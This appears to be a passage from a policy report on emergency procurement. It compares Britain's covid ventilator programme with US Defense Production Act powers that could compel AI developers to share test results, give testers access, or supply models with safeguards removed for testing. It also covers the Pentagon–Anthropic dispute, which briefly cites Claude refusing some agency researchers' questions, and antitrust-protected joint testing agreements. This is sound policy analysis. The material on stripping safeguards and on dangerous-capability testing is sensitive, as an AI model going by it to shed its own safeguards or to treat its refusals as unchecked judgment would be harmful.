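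The Ventilator Challenge cost about £277 million, of which £113 million went on designs, parts and factory capacity that the government did not use. Even with those costs included, the delivered machines cost about £18,300 each on average, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought, although the types varied too much for a close comparison. World prices had risen very fast. The department paid about £9,000 per machine for one Chinese model in an order placed between 18 and 24 March, and about £50,000 in early April, though the later price included transport.

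The National Audit Office thought the spending was reasonably well controlled in the circumstances. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was more critical and said that the targets were not properly matched to need, according to Wired-Gov's *Government "lost a crucial month" in "underprepared, slow" ventilators response*.

### Getting the machines approved

Manufacturers still had to show that their ventilators were safe. A ventilator normally needs a CE mark, which shows that an independent body has checked the design and the factory against European requirements. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), estimated that approval usually took 18 to 24 months. The MHRA could instead grant an "exceptional use authorisation", which lets hospitals use a device without the mark when the clinical need is immediate and no marked alternative is available.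 Penlon's ventilator received this authorisation less than four weeks after the panel first looked at it on 20 March.

The MHRA managed this partly by writing a new standard for the emergency. The health department had published a very basic specification on 14 March without consulting the MHRA. Four days later the MHRA replaced it with one it was prepared to approve machines against, which it kept revising as doctors learned more about the disease. Patients often needed ventilation for days or weeks, so the final version, on 10 April, gave more weight to clearing fluid from the lungs and weaning patients off the machine. A ventilator designed to the March specification could be less useful by mid-April.

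An independent laboratory measured the machines' performance and reported to the expert panel while companies were still working on designs, ordering parts and fitting out factories. Regulators had to check the factories as well as the designs, and Penlon's output rose in May as more of its sites gained approval.

The emergency approval was also more limited than a CE mark. The government acknowledged that the machines were more likely to fail and hurt someone, so it took on much of the liability. It told hospitals to use CE-marked ventilators first and relied on trained staff to notice faults and on manufacturers to recall machines quickly.

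The government stopped funding designs that fell behind. On 22 April officials recommended keeping the three participants whose machines the government later bought, and three other designs. Ministers kept five more for another two weeks, at up to £250,000 each, and dropped all five on 8 May. The Cabinet Office believed that five of the designs it abandoned, including Dyson's, could have met the standard with more time, but by then it had enough machines on the way. Other designs showed early promise but failed some tests.

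One of the health department's imports shows why the checks mattered. The department bought 750 Chinese ventilators designed for ambulances, hoping to use them in intensive care, and sent them out without the usual review at a specialist health service facility. Doctors tested them and judged them unsuitable for intensive care, so the department withdrew them and cancelled an order for another 1,250.

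GM had an easier path to approval because the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator, had cleared Ventec's parent design in 2017. But all these manufacturers needed approval to supply hospitals, so they had a strong reason to help the testers. AI developers can usually release a model without a government's approval, so a slow or inconclusive test harms them less. Ventilators also resembled steel plate more than AI models, because a laboratory could measure them against the MHRA's written standard.

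### What two countries can't show

Penlon sent out its first ventilators on 13 April, and GM began mass production the next day. The US president had ordered GM to act, while Penlon was under no such order. Both manufacturers were working from existing designs and had government funding by then, which may explain the similar timing. The dates alone don't establish whether compulsion made a difference, because it is not known what GM would have done without the order, or Penlon with one.

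The two countries also started with different industries. The United States could place rated contracts with several large medical suppliers, including Philips, General Electric and Medtronic. Britain's most promising manufacturer made a few dozen ventilators a month, and the supply chains for existing designs were mostly abroad. This limited domestic industry was one reason the Cabinet Office supported so many new designs, and it partly explains why so many of them failed.

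Falling demand makes the results even harder to judge. On 14 April, around the peak, 2,849 covid patients in England were on ventilators and 2,938 ventilator beds were empty. The Cabinet Office later cut Penlon's order, and the American health department reduced two of its contracts, so the final totals don't show how much either country could have produced. By mid-September British hospitals had received only about 2,150 of the new machines. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said in the BBC's *Coronavirus* that Britain was "lucky" the worst case had not come before the extra ventilators.

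Neither country's programme could have met that worst case in April. Britain had about 10,900 ventilators in the week of the peak, and all but about 600 were machines that its hospitals already owned or had borrowed from the private sector.

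## What can the Defense Production Act compel from an AI developer?

President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order ventilators from General Motors. A president could try to use it to obtain an AI safety test, a much less familiar purchase, through rated orders under Title I, funding under Title III, or a demand for information under section 705 of Title VII. Courts have not ruled on how any of these powers applies to an AI model. The best evidence of how they might apply is the wording of the statute and the Commerce Department's regulations, along with two attempts to use the Act on AI developers.

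### Rated orders

Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have delegated the power to several departments, and Commerce's regulations cover most industrial goods and services. A contract becomes a rated order when an agency adds a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply. The company must then rate its own orders for the parts and services it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain. By a common estimate, the Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and few cause disputes.

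Before an agency can rate orders for a programme, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security generally has to determine in writing that the programme promotes the national defence. The Act's definition of national defence covers homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production, so a programme to test whether AI models can attack power grids would have a good chance of qualifying.

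The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two further findings that a president must make: that the material is "scarce and critical", and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The report presents these as conditions on Title I in general, but the statute requires them only for orders that control how a material is distributed in the market as a whole. An order to keep a new model off the market might therefore require them, though an order for one agency's tests would not. The first finding would be hard to make for software, because its owner can copy it at will.

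Commerce's regulations also require a company to reject a rated order that it can't fill by the requested date, and to offer the earliest date it can meet. A company may reject an order if the buyer will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", if it does not supply the item or service, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A developer would probably cite all three optional grounds if the government ordered access to an unreleased model. But Commerce can direct a company to accept an order anyway, and under the statute itself the company need only be "capable" of the work.

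A company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the rating. For some emergency orders, an agency can shorten this to as little as six hours. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but an executive would take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

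Section 707 shields a company from damages for anything that resulted from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. When Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late during the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court held in 1976 that military priorities could excuse the delays, including priorities that officials had requested informally. A developer that kept paying customers waiting while it ran government tests would have a similar defence, but it could not count on the government to cover its losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange for their settlement with veterans, because section 707 provides only a defence against claims.

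Section 101 also allows the government to allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce could use this power to require a cloud company to reserve some of its computing capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. The government has rarely used this power since the Cold War.

### Money and information

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the national defence needs. It could pay for a secure computing centre for testers, or pay a company to develop better test tools. The president must personally determine that certain conditions exist before the government can use purchases or subsidies, and spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research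 Service, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027.

Presidents have used Title III money for many purposes. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October on funding for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. So there is little reason to think that AI testing would fall outside Title III. But a developer can refuse the money, as Curtiss-Wright refused its loan in 1940. New test centres also take longer to build than most emergencies last.

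Section 705 gives the president a compulsory power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials may require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, "premises or property". The main limit is that officials must need the information to administer or enforce the Act. Congress has specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and Commerce has surveyed many industries on that basis. Officials also have to define the scope of an inquiry beforehand and make sure no other agency already holds adequate data. The penalties for refusing are the same as under Title I. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish the information unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

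### Renewals and lapses

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A law of November 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation act extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026 report of the same title).

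The next extension lasted only ten weeks. It came in a stopgap government funding law, which the Senate passed by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The president signed it on 2 September 2026. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Defense Production Act's expiry to 11 December, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill covered the Act.

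In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031 and limit rated orders to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president would then have to declare an emergency before issuing a rated order during an AI incident. That would be a small hurdle in a crisis, but it would prevent routine use of rated orders for safety testing. The bill had no Senate companion as of August, and Congress was still negotiating the next defence authorisation act in late November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported.

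Section 707's protection from liability continues during a lapse, as does section 708, which lets competing companies cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the 2025 lapse, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they could probably still place rated orders under framework contracts they had already rated. If that is right, the government could keep using a rated testing contract through a lapse if it had signed one in advance, but might have no power to issue an order at all if it waited for the emergency.

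### Executive Order 14110

President Biden was the first to use the Act on AI developers, relying on its information power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order applied to companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. It required these companies to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the companies protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until official testing guidance was ready, this requirement covered any tests they had done on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

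The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. That September, Commerce proposed a quarterly reporting rule that would have given companies 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to answer follow-ups. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025.

The administration argued that the armed forces and critical infrastructure would come to depend on AI, so the government needed to know whether reliable models would be available. Opponents replied that an open-ended reporting duty for private companies was closer to regulation than to an industrial survey. No company is known to have challenged the order in court, but the companies' compliance does not show that the order was lawful, since they may simply have preferred answering to suing.

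The order also required companies only to report on tests, not to run them, so a developer that tested less had less to report. Ball and Frazier (2026) overstate this duty in *Kicking the Tires* when they write that Biden used the Act to require model testing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second attempt was a threat to use Title I. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon at first accepted those terms, but in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

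The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI for either purpose that Anthropic had ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supported the Pentagon's position, arguing that the military can't rely on a supplier that keeps a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic held to the two restrictions it had maintained since it first sold to the military.

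Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal position depended on what Hegseth was demanding. In excerpts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, he regards an order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards as more extreme than an order to supply the existing Claude without the contractual limits, which he calls "genuinely contested". The government could argue that Claude is the product and the limits are only terms of sale, but Anthropic could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude, so the government would be ordering a product that does not exist.

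Commerce's regulations forbid a company to impose different terms on a rated order than on comparable unrated ones, but they also let it refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. If Anthropic's other customers accepted similar limits, Anthropic had a fairly good argument for refusing.

Hegseth never tested this. When the deadline passed on 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and the government told defence contractors not to do business with Anthropic. The change of approach is hard to explain on the merits, because an order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as necessary to the national defence, whereas the designation treated it as a danger.

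Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again on 27 August, when she permanently blocked the designation that rested on a defence procurement statute. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim", and the judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI.

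The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation, which the government had issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and that the majority decided it did not require hostile intent.

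The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted evidence that Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. It found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

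On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before carrying out the review meant to justify it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, one designation remains in force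 and the other remains blocked.

Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its terms, but the dispute gives some idea of how a fight over a testing order might go. The first ruling took about four weeks and the appeal decision nearly seven months, and one of the two designations stayed in force throughout. A developer that thought an order unlawful might therefore have to choose between obeying it and risking prosecution long before a court settled the question. The designations gave the government a way to punish a refusal, but they did not get the Pentagon the unrestricted model it had asked for, and a designation would not get the government a safety test either.

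### Four possible orders

The easiest order to defend would require a developer to hand over the results of tests it has already run. Section 705 covers records and reports, and Executive Order 14110 is a precedent. The government would need to connect the request to the Act's purposes, for example by saying it was assessing whether the AI industry could support defence programmes safely. A court would probably accept this, particularly if the armed forces used the developer's models. The statute sets no minimum time for a reply, so the government could issue a subpoena demanding raw logs within a day or two, although the developer could ask a court to narrow the demand.

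This order would produce only information that already exists. If the developer had not run a test with the safeguards off, there would be no result to hand over. It is doubtful that section 705 lets officials demand new experiments, because a power to obtain information does not obviously include a power to make a company create it. Officials could still question the developer's engineers under oath about how the tests were done, which would help with the problem of half-hearted testing.

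An order to supply staff and computing power would fall under Title I, but the two raise different problems. Cloud companies already rent out computing power, so a rated order would be much like an order for steel. The government could make a cloud company serve its testers before other customers, at the usual price. It would be harder to make a developer supply its own computers if it has never rented them out, because the own-use exception might apply. Computing power alone would also not give the testers access to a closed model.

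Compelling help from staff is harder still. The Act covers services, so a developer that sells engineering help to large customers would have to give the government priority for the same kind of help. A developer that had sold none could object that it did not supply that service, and Commerce would have to direct it to accept the order. But section 101 excludes "contracts of employment", so the order would bind the company and not its engineers, who could resign or ask to work on something else. A government has few good options when skilled workers won't cooperate, as the South Wales miners showed in 1915.

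It is less clear whether the Act can compel access to an unreleased model, because the developer would argue that it does not yet supply the model to anyone. That argument weakens once the developer gives selected customers early access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026. It might also weaken if the developer has let CAISI test earlier models before release, because the government could describe that as a service the developer had provided within the past two years. It is uncertain whether unpaid testing counts as filling an "order", and a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to state in any voluntary agreement that it does not.

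The government could also seek access under section 705, arguing that officials may inspect a company's property, that a model is the company's property, and that the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it. No court appears to have considered this reading. It is easier to accept for a short examination on the developer's own machines than for weeks of fine-tuning or for handing over a copy. Whether the government gained access through an inspection or a rated order, the company could still release the model the next morning unless the government found a separate power to stop it.

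The government would find it hardest to order a developer to build a version of a model without safeguards if the developer did not already have one. Many developers already supply such a version to CAISI, and for them the order would be another request for access. Switching off the classifiers around a model is a configuration change, which resembles the ordinary tailoring of a product to a customer's needs. But retraining a model so that it no longer refuses requests would mean making a new product, and the developer could say that it does not supply that product.

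The government's best reply is that it regularly buys things nobody has made before. GM's ventilators are a weak precedent, since the company had already chosen to make them. Still, the statute refers to what a company is capable of, and a developer that trained a model to refuse can usually retrain it to comply.

Even if this last order were lawful, the new training would take time, and the result might differ from the model that criminals had stolen or that customers were using. An unwilling developer could also do the work badly. The government would get a more useful model by ordering access to a helpful-only version that the developer's staff had already made for their tests.

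### Could the Act support compulsory testing before release?

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models with strong cyber capabilities. AI policy researchers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued that the president had no clear authority to make developers take part. On their reading of the Act, Title I covers contracts needed for national defence, and Title III covers financial incentives. They call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the Act, and say that its information power exists to find weak points in supply chains. A duty to submit a model for vetting does not fit neatly under any of these titles when the model has little direct connection to a specific defence programme.

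They also think the government could manage without compulsion. Under their proposal, developers would voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could declare that a significant incident was imminent and use an existing fund to help vulnerable organisations protect themselves. Developers would have a reason to agree, because no developer wants to skip the government's test and then see hackers use its model days after release. That incentive would be weakest for a developer that expected bad results.

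The strongest contrary reading relies on the discretion the statute gives the president, who decides which contracts are necessary or appropriate. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and services to include work for "national defense programs and activities". On this reading, the Department of Homeland Security could set up a programme to protect the power grid from AI-assisted attacks, then place a rated order with a developer for model access and help with testing. The government would be buying a service for a defined defence programme, as it does thousands of times a year. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, observes that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, says that presidents of both parties have worked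 under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", which he regards as a fault.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of testing. Ball and Frazier mostly discuss a standing system in which every powerful model must undergo government review. Such a system would work like a licence, and nothing in the Act lets officials withhold permission to sell a product because it is unsafe. Their argument is convincing against that system, but less convincing against a single order to test a named model during an emergency, when officials could identify the defence programme that needed the test and pay for the work.

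A court might still side with the developer. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance, and control over the release of frontier models might well count as one. But judges sometimes give the executive more room in national security cases. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit did this in the Anthropic litigation, resolving ambiguity in the government's favour. A one-off testing order would benefit more from this deference than a permanent review system, because the emergency would be easier to prove and the burden on the industry smaller.

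### Constitutional objections

Even if the Act authorised an order, a developer could object to it on constitutional grounds, mainly under the Bill of Rights. *Youngstown* would be less of an obstacle than it was for Truman if the government could point to a section of the Act that covered its demand.

Taking a model or its secrets without payment would raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. In most cases this would affect how much the government owes more than whether it can test the model, since a company can usually claim compensation afterwards. But the government could owe a large sum if a model leaked while government testers had it.

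The Fourth Amendment also limits inspections, because it protects business premises from unreasonable searches. Outside a few closely regulated industries, the Supreme Court has generally required a warrant, or at least a chance to challenge a demand before an independent judge. Section 705 would help to meet this requirement because it lets the government ask a court to enforce its demands. Going to court would take time, but a team that arrived at a data centre unannounced and insisted on running a model would have a weak legal case.

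Free speech is the least settled objection. If officials issued a testing order to punish a developer for criticising them, the company could claim retaliation and rely on Judge Lin's ruling, although the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on the same events. A developer could also argue that the order compels speech. Courts have treated computer code as expression in some cases, and the developer could say that its model's refusals reflect the company's own views about what the model ought to say, so being made to train them away would be like being made to rewrite a book. The government would answer that a private test version is a tool the public never sees, and that regulators routinely require companies to build and test equipment.

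The closest precedent did not settle whether the government can force a company to write software. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected that the order went beyond the law the FBI had relied on, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. It was especially worried that the tool could be used to unlock other phones if it leaked. AI developers have much the same worry about models without safeguards. After about six weeks the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. The government would be less likely to find another way into a closed AI model.

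## How do legally protected voluntary agreements work?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also lets a federal department sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. Companies that keep to its terms have a defence if someone later accuses them of breaking antitrust law. A testing agreement between one developer and CAISI doesn't need this protection, because the developer isn't agreeing anything with a competitor. The protection matters when developers want to help test each other's models or hold back releases together.

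### Why cooperation might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the motive. Companies that break the law risk criminal prosecution and lawsuits for three times the plaintiffs' losses.

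Sharing test sets is probably the safest kind of cooperation under antitrust law. In 2014 the federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this policy as a model for AI companies, but warns that it may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Test results are more sensitive than the tests, because a rival's scores on an unreleased model reveal its progress. Lawfare notes that antitrust law is less certain when companies need access to each other's pre-release models.

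Lending staff raises the same problem, since evaluators would see a competitor's product before its customers did. A developer might also want the rival to promise not to hire the borrowed staff, but the Justice Department has treated bare no-hire agreements as illegal.

Agreements on release dates carry the most antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model failed a safety test would stop work on it, and its rivals would pause work on similar models. A court could treat a formal agreement of this kind as a limit on output, which would make it illegal per se. A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault"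 on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks the developers would face less legal risk if each signed a separate contract with an auditor that ran the tests and triggered the pauses, though one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

Companies can seek weaker reassurance without section 708. A law on joint research limits antitrust plaintiffs to their actual losses if the companies have notified the government of their project, and the Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration on request. Just Security argues that neither option suits fast-moving AI safety work, because reviews often take months and the companies seldom have the formal contracts that the research law expects. Reviews can be quicker in a crisis. In 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer covid-related requests within seven days. But state attorneys general don't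 have to follow a federal decision not to sue.

### From a threat to an agreement

Section 708, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), requires the president to find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The word "may" makes this requirement fairly easy to meet. The president can then delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, who sponsors the agreement. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.

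Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs. The sponsor must publish seven days' notice of each meeting. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC take part, and the government keeps a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting, for example to protect classified information or trade secrets.

The agreement takes effect only after the sponsor certifies that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also publish a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement can leave the details of how the companies will carry it out to a document called a "plan of action", which needs its own certificate and finding.

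Companies must keep records of their work under the agreement and let officials inspect those records. A federal employee must attend the companies' meetings. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time. Otherwise it lasts five years, and officials can extend it for another five if they repeat the certificate and finding.

Congress added a shortcut in 2009 for an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". If the president personally determines that a particular agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and publish some of the notices later. An AI-assisted attack that shut down part of the power grid would probably qualify, but an alarming test result before release would not. Even with the shortcut, the Attorney General would have to make the finding about competition before the agreement took effect.

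Section 708 does not expire with most of the Act, so these agreements remain available during a lapse. A plaintiff might cite a 1975 provision that denies immunity for conduct after the Act's "expiration or repeal", but this argument seems weak while section 708 itself is in force.

### What the defence covers

A company still has to raise the defence in court, where it has the burden of proof. It must show that it followed the rules, that its action fell within the approved agreement or plan, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side proves that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defence also covers the talks that produce an agreement, which would otherwise carry antitrust risk.

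The defence applies to federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State", but lawyers disagree about whether that includes state consumer protection law. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, argue that it should, because plaintiffs often add consumer claims to antitrust suits over the same conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) finds this hard to reconcile with the statute, whose definition of antitrust law leaves out "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Research Service's reading fits the text better, so a careful company would assume it could still face consumer claims.

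Like section 707, section 708 protects companies that break contracts with customers. It gives them a defence if the main cause of the breach was something they did under the voluntary agreement during an emergency, but they must still do what they can to limit the customer's losses.

### How Congress narrowed the immunity

The original protection was much broader. Under the 1950 Act, a company was immune for any act or omission that the president requested under a voluntary agreement. The government approved 30 agreements within a year, according to Toto and colleagues, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and trucks. Oil companies used another agreement to reroute supplies after Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951.

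Congress came to think that this gave too little weight to competition. For a time it limited the immunity to agreements on military equipment, then lifted that restriction in 1969. In 1975 it replaced the immunity with a defence that a company could use only if it had acted in good faith. A Senate report said that Congress should grant antitrust immunity only in language that "limits and narrows" it. The 1975 law also introduced most of today's rules on meetings, transcripts and monitoring.

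By 1991 Congress had decided that the good-faith test was too vague and too hard to prove, so it required plaintiffs to show instead that a company had set out to break the law. In 2009 it extended the life of an agreement from two years to five and removed wording that tied agreements to preparedness programmes and expanding production. Removing that wording helps the case for an AI agreement, because a safety test produces information rather than more goods.

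### Ships and tankers

The longest-running agreements concern shipping. The Maritime Administration, part of the Transportation Department, sponsors one under which tanker owners agree to supply ships if the Pentagon can't charter enough in a war. A second, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement of 1997, covers cargo lines, which commit capacity in three stages, rising to at least half of their American-flagged fleet in the last. The defence lets competing lines plan together how to share ships and cargo space.

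These companies promise capacity in advance, and cargo lines that join get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon has never activated the 1997 agreement, because it found enough ships through ordinary contracts. The agreement is good evidence that companies will sign a standing agreement for a commercial reward, but weak evidence about how such an agreement works in an emergency.

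### FEMA's pandemic agreement

On 27 March 2020, the day he signed the order to General Motors, President Trump authorised voluntary agreements for the pandemic. On 12 May FEMA announced a public meeting. It held the meeting on 21 May and received 34 written comments. FEMA published the *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) on 17 August, nearly five months after the authorisation.

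Companies could join only if FEMA invited them. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021), a January fact sheet, says a "wide range" of manufacturers, distributors and industry associations had signed, but names none of them. Signing committed a company to very little, because the specific duties came in plans of action that each company could accept or decline. Members paid their own costs unless FEMA agreed otherwise.

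The first plan covered protective equipment such as masks and gowns. In May 2021 FEMA added plans for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases (Federal Register, 2021). The test-kit plan set up six subcommittees, including one for swabs and another for pipette tips and the fluid that preserves samples. Their members were to help FEMA estimate needs and make the best use of available supplies. If kits ran short, members could advise on who should get them, but FEMA made the decision.

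FEMA tried to keep competitors from exchanging commercial secrets. Companies would normally send their data to the agency, which would combine it and remove names before passing it on. They could share sensitive information directly with each other only when necessary and under close supervision. A company that received a rival's data could use it only for the plan, and FEMA would ask it to delete the data afterwards unless the record-keeping rules required otherwise.

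A company could leave by giving 15 days' written notice, though it still had to meet obligations it had already taken on. It kept the antitrust defence only for what it had done as a member. FEMA could also remove a company.

There is little public evidence that the agreement increased supplies. The January 2021 fact sheet reported one plan in operation and gave no figures for additional equipment. The plan for medical devices came almost nine months after General Motors delivered its last ventilator. Better planning may have prevented some shortages later in the pandemic, but the agreement came too late to help with the first wave.

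The agreement's five-year term ended on 17 August 2025. Officials could have extended it by publishing a new certificate and finding, but it is unclear whether they did. In September 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services still described the agreement as current on its *Title VII* web page.

### A testing agreement for AI developers

Suppose several AI developers, cloud companies and outside evaluators sign a section 708 agreement in ordinary times. A year later, one of the developers finds that its new model can break into the computers that run a power grid, and officials suspect that its rivals' models can do the same. The commerce secretary, who is Senate-confirmed, could sponsor the agreement, and CAISI could manage the tests. The table shows what the agreement might say and how far existing law or practice supports each clause.

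| Clause | What it would say | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The secretary starts a testing plan that officials approved in advance | Supported: the shipping agreements also wait for activation |
| Membership | Companies join by invitation | Supported, if members are "reasonably representative" of the industry |
| Test sets | Members send private test sets to CAISI, which runs them and limits who sees them | Supported: FEMA planned to handle company data in a similar way |
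| Computing power | Members reserve computers, and the secretary decides which tests use them | Supported: shipping lines commit capacity in a similar way |
| Evaluators | Members' staff work under CAISI on a rival's unreleased model | Untested |
| Safeguards-off access | Members give the joint team a version of their model without safeguards | Untested |
| Release dates | Members delay similar models until the tests finish, for 30 days at most | Untested |
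| Records | Members keep minutes and data, and officials can inspect them | Supported: the statute requires it |
| Leaving | Members give 15 days' notice but complete any test already under way | Supported: FEMA's agreement had similar terms |

The clause on evaluators would go further than FEMA's agreement, which tried to keep competitors from seeing each other's secrets. People who had spent two weeks probing a rival's model would remember what they had learned, so deleting files afterwards would be of limited use. CAISI could reduce the risk by giving borrowed staff only tasks its own testers couldn't do and barring them from related product work for some months. That would make lending them more expensive for their employers.

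Section 708 would help a developer if a rival or customer brought an antitrust suit over the joint testing, but not if a model given to testers without its safeguards leaked and someone used it to attack a hospital. Developers would probably want all the testing done on their own machines, and might ask the government to accept some of the liability, as Britain did for ventilators.

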